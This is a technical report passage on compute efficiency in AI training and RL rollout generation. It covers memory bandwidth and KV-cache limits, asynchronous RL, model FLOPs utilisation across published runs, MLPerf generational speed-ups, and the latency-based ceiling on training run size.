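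Epoch AI also fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of the preceding model, Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth, with a further 5 milliseconds of delay per token. Real generation is therefore much slower than the speeds in the table. The bandwidth figure includes time lost to communication between chips, which the calculation does not model separately.

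Companies that serve models to users can use the idle arithmetic units to process the prompts of new requests, because the chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together. Epoch AI finds that with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 requests per rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it becomes the limit at about 130. RL on maths problems involves little of this work, because the prompts are short and the answers long. RL on agent tasks involves more, because the model has to read the output of every command it runs.

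### Pooling memory across a rack

A larger scale-up domain helps because its chips can share one copy of the weights. The next table compares eight GB200 chips with a full rack of 72, using Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights (500 gigabytes) and rollouts of 25,000 tokens.

| | 8 chips | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total HBM | 1.5 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Left for caches | 1.0 TB | 12.9 TB |
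| Rollouts that fit, per chip | 151 | 219 |
| Reading time per token, with 50 rollouts per chip | 12.9 ms | 6.0 ms |

In the rack, the weights take up less of each chip's memory, so 45 per cent more rollouts fit on each chip. Each chip also has fewer weights to read, so if the number of rollouts per chip stays the same, each rollout can run about twice as fast.

These figures leave out the time chips spend communicating, which also has to be short. DeepSeek-V3 needs its 116 exchanges for every token in a rollout. If each exchange took 20 microseconds longer, each token would take 2.3 milliseconds longer, and a rollout of 30,000 tokens would take more than a minute longer.

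When the caches outgrow HBM, the software has to discard some and recalculate them later, or move them to slower storage. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider. Eight B300 chips ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 512 coding sessions at once. With HBM alone, 60 per cent of the chips' work in reading context repeated work from earlier in the same session. Adding shared flash storage for the caches increased output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA has an interest in that result, and the test simulated users, not training. But agents in RL also pause while their commands run, and their caches occupy HBM even though the agents are producing no tokens.

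### Waiting for the longest rollouts

In synchronous RL, the update cannot begin until the last rollout finishes. Suppose most rollouts have 5,000 tokens, a few have 40,000, and each is generated at 50 tokens per second. Most finish after 100 seconds and the last after 800. For much of those 800 seconds, each chip has only a few rollouts left, which puts it close to the first row of the Rubin table. *Seer* (2025) reports that this tail of long rollouts can take nearly half of the generation time.

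*Part II* (2025), which presents a training system called ROLL Flash, notes that adding GPUs shortens the update but barely reduces the delay from long rollouts. Faster memory does reduce that delay, because a rollout running alone can go no faster than the chips can read the weights. Neither more GPUs nor faster memory helps when an agent is waiting for a test suite to finish or a web page to load.

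Developers also have to trade total output against the speed of each rollout. Nexithon Technologies cites two results for Vera Rubin NVL72 from MLPerf Endpoints, a test of text generation. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 per request. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second in total and 161 per request. A rollout of 40,000 tokens would take 21 minutes at the first speed and 4 minutes at the second. The first setting uses the hardware far more efficiently, but the whole run has to wait longer for its slowest rollouts.

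Some remedies don't change the learning itself. *DARTS* (2026) describes one, RollPacker, which starts more prompts than the update needs. Once enough have finished, it sets the rest aside and runs them together later, so long rollouts mostly wait for other long rollouts.

Another is speculative decoding, which *Seer* recommends for the tail. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. Reading the weights once can therefore produce several tokens. Done properly, this gives the same distribution of answers as the large model alone. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for a fixed number of requests, as long as memory speed is the limit. Memory speed is most limiting in the tail, where the arithmetic units are almost idle.

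### Learning from slightly outdated rollouts

Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting chips start new rollouts before the old ones are finished. Each update uses whichever rollouts are ready. A long rollout may finish several updates after it began, so part or all of it may come from an outdated version of the model. *History Rhymes* (2025) measures this "off-policyness" as the number of updates between the version that wrote the rollout and the version that learns from it.

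The learning rule has to allow for the difference. A common correction compares how likely the two versions are to write each token:

r = probability under the current version / probability under the version that wrote it

If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, r is 1.5. Multiplying the token's effect on the update by r corrects for the current version being more likely to write it. Very large ratios could let a few tokens dominate the update, so PPO, a widely used method, stops rewarding changes that take r outside a narrow band such as 0.8 to 1.2. As rollouts get older, more tokens fall outside the band and the model can learn less from them.

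Systems differ in how they treat a rollout that is still running when new weights arrive. *History Rhymes* describes designs that interrupt the rollout and continue it with the new weights, so different versions of the model write different parts of it. The Chinese company Moonshot used a milder form for Kimi K2, cutting off very long answers and resuming them in the next step. *DORA* (2026) instead runs several versions of the model side by side, so an update need not interrupt a long rollout. ROLL Flash limits how many versions old a rollout may be.

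DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all of its RL tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The same chips alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model, so the engineers don't have to decide how many to assign to each job. The software keeps a set number of rollouts in progress and interrupts them once enough others have finished for an update. DeepSeek's engineers also tried starting a new prompt only when a whole GRPO group had finished, but a single long rollout could then delay its group, and the number of rollouts in progress kept dropping.

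Removing the tail completely would make a run about 1.7 times as fast if generation takes 83 per cent of the run and the tail takes half of the generation time. These are the highest shares that *Laminar* and *Seer* give, so a typical run would probably gain less from this change alone.

Researchers disagree about whether asynchronous training harms the model. *Part II* holds that it can raise throughput without sacrificing performance, but *DARTS* warns that outdated rollouts can make training unstable and the resulting model worse. *Seer* observed in late 2025 that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because models learned more reliably with it. In July 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* still described most large-scale RL as synchronous. DeepSeek's switch is good evidence that a leading developer can manage the problem,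 but it is not a controlled comparison. The effect on the model probably depends on how old the rollouts are allowed to get.

Developers can also generate rollouts on one set of chips and update the weights on another, which lets them buy different hardware for each job, such as Google's TPU 8i for generation and TPU 8t for updates. After each update, the generating chips need a copy of the new weights, which is 100 gigabytes for the example model at 8 bits per weight. If eight chips share a copy and each receives its part at 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes a quarter of a second, which is short compared with rollouts that last for minutes.

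### Generation capacity and peak arithmetic

Peak FLOP per second can be a very poor guide to how fast a chip generates text. Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index for this reason, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. The index, which Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It holds the workload fixed, models how much of it each chip can handle, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

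Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads in the index, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Part of the gap comes from the number of chips linked together. A GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

Memory capacity can have an even larger effect. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of HBM. Storing Kimi K2.6's weights takes 500 of those, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for caches. In a GB300 rack holding the same model, each chip has about 280 gigabytes left for caches, sixteen times as much. An operator could join several H100 servers to make more room, but generating each token would then depend on the slower network between servers.

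Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test supports this. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can run at once within set speed limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for a GB300 rack and 1.4 for the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

But minimum speed requirements can exaggerate such differences. In a provisional MLPerf result that Koparkar reports, Vera Rubin generated more than ten times as many tokens per watt as GB300 when every request had to receive at least 50 tokens per second. To meet that requirement, the GB300 system ran 48 requests on 48 chips, while Rubin ran 1,024 on 32. With only one request per chip, the GB300 system used its memory bandwidth about as inefficiently as possible. In RL, no users are waiting for replies, so a developer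 can run more rollouts at once and accept a lower speed for each. New hardware will therefore probably improve RL less than it improves serving agents. In MLPerf Training, Rubin was up to twice as fast per chip as GB300.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data to calculate growth across all the world's chips. The results are the growth rates mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold for agentic generation and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, so generation capacity per unit of arithmetic rose by nearly 80 per cent in a year. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing capacity 3.4-fold.

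In an RL run that spends 83 per cent of its time generating, doubling the speed of generation alone would make the whole run 71 per cent faster, while doubling the speed of the updates alone would make it only 9 per cent faster. If generation alone became about five times as fast, it would take as long as the updates. Beyond that point, speeding up the updates would save more time than speeding up generation by the same factor.

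## How much of their peak speed real training runs achieve

Chips get closer to their peak speed in ordinary training than in generating rollouts. Even so, developers' published MFU figures for ordinary training range from 8 to 55 per cent, and most of those from 2026 are near 20 per cent. The shortfall comes partly from chips waiting for data, but also from power limits, untuned software and the way people calculate MFU.

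### Reported figures

In 2022, Google introduced MFU in its paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The paper reported 46 per cent for PaLM and 21 per cent for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on V100s two years earlier. In 2024, ByteDance reached 55 per cent with its training system MegaScale on a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 the same year.

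Recently reported figures are lower. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Its pretraining on 6,144 GB300s ran at 21 per cent of peak speed once it had stabilised. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21 per cent on much older A100s, with highs of 31 per cent.

The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, based on a calculation explained below and the speeds NVIDIA's engineers measured when training the same model on H100s and GB200s.

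| Model | Chips | Format of the peak | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 16-bit | 21% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| MegaScale's 175B model (2024) | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's test | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 19% |
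| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's test | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 21% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 16-bit | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% |

The first four models are dense, meaning that every token uses all of the weights, while DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are mixture-of-experts models. This difference seems to affect MFU more than the age of the chip does. NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 trillion FLOP per second for each GB200 on the dense Llama 3.1 405B, or 39 per cent of the 8-bit peak, while its engineers got 1,048 trillion from the same type of chip on DeepSeek-V3. Low MFU in a mixture-of-experts model does not necessarily mean that compute is wasted. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the growth of training compute, cites scaling research in which such models reached a given quality with less compute than dense ones.

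Training on long texts lowers MFU further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 per cent when Reflection trained it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7 per cent at 512,000. The 7.7 per cent figure probably understates how busy the chips were, because Reflection's formula leaves out attention, which can take up much more of the arithmetic in long texts. EngGPT2's MFU fell to 8 per cent in a middle stage of training on 64 chips. Its developers blame extra processing that depended on the data.

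OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models, but none appears to have published an MFU for its current ones. The most detailed recent figures therefore come from smaller developers and NVIDIA, and may not be typical of the largest runs.

### One run, several percentages

DeepSeek did not give an MFU in its technical report, but the report contains enough to calculate one. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours:

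6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

2.664 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

Dividing the first by the second gives 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The H800's peak is 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so MFU is 35 per cent of one or 17 per cent of the other. DeepSeek performed most of the large multiplications at 8 bits, which makes 17 per cent the better measure of how much capacity it left unused. For comparing useful work per chip with Llama 3's, 35 per cent is better. (Both are slightly low, since the rule of six omits part of attention.)

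Training runs on newer chips vary more in the share of peak speed they achieve. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip when pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. The table shows this speed and two others as fractions of each peak.

| Measured speed (10¹² FLOP/s per chip) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Share of 4-bit peak |
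|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800: 343 | 35% | 17% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB300: 1,648 | 66% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB200: 1,960 | 78% | 39% | 20% |

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) by dividing the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, and notes that the result can exceed 100 per cent. It also counts attention as if every token drew on the whole text, though tokens draw only on earlier ones. In its test model, with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, attention makes up 22 per cent of the operations counted. Half of those attention operations are unnecessary, and leaving them out of the count would lower MFU by a ninth.

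When a run mixes formats, no single peak applies. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, use an average weighted by operations:

effective peak = total FLOP / sum over formats of (FLOP in that format / peak for that format)

If DeepSeek-V3 had run nine-tenths of its operations at 8 bits and the rest at 16, the effective peak would have been 1,799 trillion operations per second and MFU 19 per cent.

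Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA also saw the peak speed used to calculate MFU change during a run. A model was training on 6,144 GB200s in a mixture of 4, 8 and 16 bits, and the engineers sometimes switched to 16 bits alone to look for faults. The chips delivered roughly the same useful FLOP per second, but MFU went up because the 16-bit peak is lower. In this run, the 4-bit and 8-bit formats added almost no speed despite their higher peaks.

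Some published figures are wrong. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54 per cent, which seemed to place it among the best at NVIDIA, but counters on the chips showed 26 per cent. The training software counted operations as if the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, when the model had compressed these to 512, so the count was about three times too high. Correcting it lowered the MFU to 18 per cent. Errors like this are easy to make with a new model design, because someone has to derive the operation count by hand.

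### Whole fleets, failed runs and experiments

Developers usually publish the MFU of a single successful run. Averages over all of an organisation's jobs are published less often and tend to be lower.

In one review at NVIDIA, training jobs averaged about 20 per cent of peak speed over two weeks, measured as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Pedersen and colleagues consider 35 to 50 per cent healthy. MFU was available for only about a fifth of the workloads. A separate set of 608 jobs on H100s, from August and September 2025, averaged 25 per cent. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35 per cent, those on 1,536 averaged 12 and those on 5,888 averaged 14, so job size was evidently not the only influence.

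For jobs with no reported utilisation, NVIDIA now estimates it from the chips' own counters. It multiplies the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum. This estimate is slightly higher than MFU because it includes recalculated activations and the padding added to awkwardly sized matrices. Across 54.8 million GPU-hours, or about 76,000 chips running for a month, NVIDIA (2026) found an average of 17.2 per cent for general language-model training. Its best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40 per cent. The average is probably low because few jobs are big enough to justify weeks of tuning. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since NVIDIA designs these chips and writes much of their software.

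The waste can have trivial causes. One team at NVIDIA was training a robotics model on 256 H100s with a debugging option switched on by mistake. The option made the software run a check through the CPUs before every exchange between chips, while the arithmetic units sat idle. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

xAI's MFU was lower, at about 11 per cent in recent weeks on a stock of around 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo reported in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival called this very low but said most competitors found it hard to get past 40 per cent. According to the article, part of the problem is uneven demand, as researchers stop to study results before starting the next job. If the memo's average includes such pauses, it is not comparable with the MFU of a single run.

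Beam was a successful run, but it achieved much less of its chips' peak speed than its headline figure suggests. The model needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 per cent of what 6,144 chips could have done in 21.9 days at peak speed. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and after a restart MFU took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of its normal level. These slow recoveries lowered average MFU from 21 to 18 per cent. MFU also excludes stopped time and discarded steps, which reduced goodput to 77 per cent.

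Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went on the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent for its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide margins of error because Denain and Wu had to assume an MFU to convert FLOP into money. They also expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between jobs. Better memory would do little to reduce most of these problems.

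### Where the growth in training compute came from

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. It attributes this growth to more chips, longer runs and better chips. It does not list higher utilisation, which could not have contributed much, because raising MFU from GPT-3's 21 per cent to 100 per cent would have increased compute less than 5-fold.

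Training compute equals chips × peak speed per chip × MFU × time, so we can split the growth in compute between any two runs into these factors if we know their MFU. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 3 405B about 3.8 × 10²⁵, roughly 120 times as many. Peak speed at 16 bits rose from 125 trillion to 989 trillion FLOP per second, a factor of 8, and MFU about doubled. The remaining factor of 8 came from chips and time together, which rose from about 3.3 million chip-hours to 27 million.

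The same calculation isn't possible for later frontier runs. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 24,000 A100s, and that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 took perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ on about 100,000 H100s. But these estimates assume 40 per cent utilisation, so they can't show whether MFU changed.

Among models with better data, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are useful to compare because they needed almost the same amount of compute. The table gives the factor by which each quantity differs between them. MFU is measured against the 16-bit peak and, for Beam, over the whole 21.9 days.

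| From | To | Training compute | MFU | Peak speed | Chips × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Llama 3 405B | 120 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 or GPT-4.5 (estimates) | 15 | 1 (assumed) | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Beam | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Training Beam took a fifth more chip-hours than training DeepSeek-V3, even though Beam's chips had 2.3 times the peak speed. The comparison is slightly unfair to Reflection, which trained Beam, because its total includes 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work. DeepSeek's total may also leave out interruptions, since it is exactly 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. In steady operation, each of Beam's chips delivered about 470 trillion useful FLOP per second, which is still only 1.4 times DeepSeek's 343 trillion.

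Reflection's chips also had more than twice the memory bandwidth of DeepSeek's, and their fast links had 4.5 times the speed, although its network between racks was no faster than DeepSeek's InfiniBand. A lack of bandwidth therefore probably doesn't explain the small gain. Reflection was training its first open model and did its multiplications at 16 bits, while DeepSeek did most of its at 8 bits and had written its software to work around its hardware's weaknesses. Reflection's engineers found at least one large improvement of this kind. Their normalisation program occupied so many of the chip's small processors that the communication programs could not run at the same time, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10 per cent.

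### How much higher utilisation could add

If most chips run at 20 per cent of their peak, the other 80 per cent looks like a large reserve of cheap computing power, and the computer scientist Dan Fu bases part of his case for further progress on it. Compared with the growth in training compute, it is not that large. When compute grows 5-fold a year, a single improvement by a factor of k is worth

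12 × ln k / ln 5 months of growth

Raising MFU from 20 to 60 per cent triples a cluster's output, which equals about eight months of growth in training compute. Raising it from 40 to 60 per cent equals three months. Raising it from 20 to 100 per cent would equal only a year, and MFU could not rise any further.

Tripling MFU matters more to a developer with a fixed budget. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and at that rate a threefold gain takes two years and nine months.

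It is unclear whether training runs can reach 60 per cent, since the highest figure in the first table is 55. Power is one obstacle, because chips slow their clocks when they draw too much power or get too hot. When Pedersen and colleagues ran an H100 on nothing but large 16-bit matrix multiplications, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the specified peak assumes 1,830. At the lower clock speed, the chip could reach at most 74 per cent of its peak, however quickly its data arrived. Continuous multiplication on a GB200 gave readings of around 55 per cent.

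The small headroom does not mean that memory and links have been unimportant, since without better ones MFU would have fallen as the chips sped up. Suppose GPT-3's V100s spent 21 per cent of each step on arithmetic at full speed and the rest on moving data and waiting. If only the arithmetic had become 8 times as fast, a step would have taken

0.79 + 0.21/8 = 0.82

of its former time. Training would have sped up by a factor of 1.2, and MFU would have dropped to 3 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because transfers and arithmetic overlap and some of the 79 per cent was arithmetic below full speed. But NVIDIA cites a measurement from 2021 that supports the general point. In training BERT, matrix products made up 99.8 per cent of the operations and took only 61 per cent of the time. Making those products 8 times as fast would have roughly doubled the speed of training.

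The breakdown of growth attributes a factor of 8 to peak speed, but that factor is partly due to memory, links and software. Memory bandwidth rose only 3.7-fold from the V100 to the H100, and programs such as FlashAttention made up some of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that training can do without the fastest links. NVIDIA's engineers got 368 trillion FLOP per second from each H100 when training DeepSeek-V3, only 7 per cent more than DeepSeek got from the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed but less than half the NVLink bandwidth. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two teams used different software and NVIDIA's run was a speed test with tokens spread evenly across experts. Still, the small gap suggests that DeepSeek's workarounds recovered most of the speed it would otherwise have lost to slow links.

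### Speed-ups in MLPerf

MLPerf Training offers a more direct test, since manufacturers train the same models on successive generations of chips, often in equal numbers. The speed-up from one generation to the next should match the increase in peak speed if arithmetic limits training, or the increase in bandwidth if bandwidth does.

For 2025, NVIDIA reports that 512 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) trained Llama 3.1 405B to the required quality in 269 minutes, while 512 GB200s took 121 minutes. In the next MLPerf round, NVIDIA was 1.9 times as fast with GB300s as with GB200s. By June 2026, the GB300 was at most 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as the GB300 across seven benchmarks.

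The table compares these speed-ups with the hardware improvements. We assume that the submissions used 8 bits in the first round of 2025 and 4 bits later, except for the GB200 in the second row, which used 8. The speed for Rubin's fast links is the 3.6 terabytes per second that NVIDIA gives with its MLPerf results. Using the 3 terabytes per second in the current specification would make the increase 1.7-fold. The speed for Rubin's outside network includes only the ConnectX-9 adapters, at 1.6 terabits per second per chip.

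| Comparison | Speed-up in training | Peak speed | HBM bandwidth | Fast links | Outside network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 (2025) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 to GB300 (2025) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GB200 to GB300 (June 2026) | up to 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GB300 to Rubin (November 2026) | 1.4–2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Peak speed, memory bandwidth and fast links all improved by similar amounts from H100 to GB200, so it is hard to tell from that change which of them limits training speed. The network outside the fast links is probably not the bottleneck at that scale, since training became more than twice as fast although that network did not improve.

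The move from GB200 to GB300 is more informative because neither HBM nor NVLink became faster. Training nevertheless took little more than half as long, so their bandwidth cannot have been the main limit on this dense model. NVIDIA credits faster 4-bit arithmetic and 1.5 times as much HBM, and says the new chip also computes softmax twice as fast. The narrower numbers also meant less data to move. But training sped up by much less than the threefold increase in peak speed, so MFU fell. If the GB200s ran at 39 per cent of their 8-bit peak, the GB300s ran at about 25 per cent of their 4-bit peak.

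Rubin's results are harder to attribute to any one component:

| Benchmark | Number of chips | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

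In four of the seven tests, the speed-up is smaller than the improvement in any of the components compared above, including the 1.6-fold rise in 16-bit peak speed, so part of the time must go to something that improved less, such as delays in starting transfers, work on the CPUs, or programs not yet tuned for the chip. NVIDIA says later reruns with newer software shortened three of the Rubin times, but MLPerf has not verified those results. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because generating rollouts depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and Rubin has 2.4 times as much of it. Waiting for long rollouts or other fixed delays may have taken up a good part of that run.

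DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark with the most traffic between chips, gained the most, and it also used the most chips. Going from 256 Rubins to 1,024 kept more than 97 per cent of the speed per chip, so the links were still working well at that size. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA kept 85 per cent of the speed per chip when it went from 512 Blackwell chips to 5,120, so ten times as many chips gave 8.5 times the speed.

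Results from the cloud provider Nebius help to separate the benefit of a rack from that of its chips. With 32 chips, a GB300 rack trained the FLUX.1 model 18 per cent faster than servers with eight B300s each. With eight chips, the rack was 11 to 12 per cent faster on two language models. Eight chips share fast links in both systems, so the rack's larger group of fast-linked chips cannot explain the lead at that size. The larger group may account for only about 5 of the 18 per cent at 32 chips, though the tests used different models. All three models are small, and a large mixture-of-experts model would gain more from the rack.

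MLPerf runs last only a few minutes or hours and manufacturers tune them intensively, so their results differ noticeably from those of the average job in NVIDIA's own fleet. In these runs, higher peak speed increases training speed, but by a smaller proportion, and extra bandwidth keeps that increase from shrinking further. The results therefore do not support the idea of a single bottleneck.

### How long a run can last

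Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expects runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months.

The reason is economic. A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and a run keeps the ones it starts with. By the standards of the release date, a run of T years is then worth

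T × e^(−g × T)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result 3-fold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Hence g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months.

The last few months of such a run add little. Extending a run from 3 months to 8.6 multiplies the raw compute by 2.9, about as much as tripling MFU would. But the longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, and after allowing for that, it is worth only 1.5 times as much as the 3-month run. A developer who can add new chips or improve the software during the run loses less by starting early, and Epoch AI thinks adding chips partway is feasible.

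On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, the 5-fold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate by training on more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading runs across several sites.

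## The largest training run that data movement allows

Once training runs stop getting longer, developers who want larger ones need faster chips or more of them. Either way, each chip spends less time computing its share of an update, but the amount of data it has to move falls more slowly or not at all. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that data movement makes a three-month run inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and impossible above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

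### The 2024 model

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replace the transformer with a simpler network. Each of its L layers multiplies its input by two large weight matrices in sequence. In the sparse version, each layer has E experts and every token goes to one of them. The model leaves out attention scores, normalisation and other small steps.

For a given amount of training compute, the numbers of parameters and tokens follow the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding from DeepMind that a dense model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Rules of thumb set the number of layers and the batch size. A program then searches combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, estimates how long each would take, and looks for the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. Its estimates account for arithmetic, traffic at each level of a chip's memory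 and on fast and slow links, and the fixed delay before each operation.

### Why larger runs leave each chip less to do

Smaller matrix multiplications move more data per operation, and adding chips means cutting each multiplication into smaller pieces. If a developer splits a multiplication among eight chips by halving all three dimensions, each chip gets an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation. With enough cuts, any multiplication becomes limited by data movement.

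Larger models have bigger multiplications, but these don't grow as fast as the number of chips needed to train the models in the same time. Suppose a developer wants 100 times as much training compute in the same three months and buys 100 times as many chips. By the Chinchilla rule, the model gets 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many tokens. In the baseline version of the 2024 model, the batch grows with the sixth root of compute, or 2.2-fold. One update then takes 22 times as much arithmetic, spread over 100 times as many chips, so each chip does about a fifth as much work per update. The run also needs 4.6 times as many updates, so each one has to finish in about a fifth of the time.

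Updates have to run one after another, and so do the layers within each update. Even in a pipeline, every microbatch has to pass through all the layers in order and then back through them.

### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips and bandwidth, every matrix multiplication would take some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, however small the matrices were, and sending results between chips takes a few microseconds more. They set the total, t_L, at 9 microseconds.

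In the forward pass, each layer has two multiplications that must follow one another, and in the backward pass it has two more, since the weights' gradients can wait. One update therefore takes at least

4 × L × t_L

which is 3.6 milliseconds for 100 layers. In a time t of three months, or 7.8 million seconds, at most 2.2 billion updates fit. With a batch b of 4 million tokens, the model can learn from at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Dividing by 20 gives the largest number of parameters, N:

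N = b × t / (80 × L × t_L)

This comes to about 430 trillion. Each token needs 3 multiply-accumulates for every parameter it uses, and in a model with E experts it uses N/E of them. Training on 20N tokens thus takes 3 × (N/E) × 20N, or 60N²/E. Substituting the formula for N gives the latency limit:

T = (3 / 320E) × (b × t / (L × t_L))² multiply-accumulates

For a dense model, E is 1 and T is 1.1 × 10³¹ multiply-accumulates. Each counts as two FLOP, so the limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

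Because these terms are squared, doubling the batch or the length of the run quadruples the limit, while doubling the number of layers or the latency cuts it to a quarter. Squaring also magnifies errors in the inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

Most chips would be idle most of the time in a run at this limit. Keeping the pipeline full takes about two microbatches per layer. A chip that handles one layer then does six multiplications for each of 2L microbatches, or 12L in a row instead of 4L. That cuts the largest model to a third of the size and its training compute to a ninth, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

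In a forecast of AI scaling to 2030, Epoch AI arrived at a similar range from different assumptions. It allowed nine months and a batch of 60 million tokens, but counted eight successive multiplications per layer at 13.7 microseconds each. If all of these exchanges stayed inside one server, the largest run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Exchanges between servers take longer. Epoch AI's formula for the minimum time of a multiplication and the all-reduce after it, in microseconds, is

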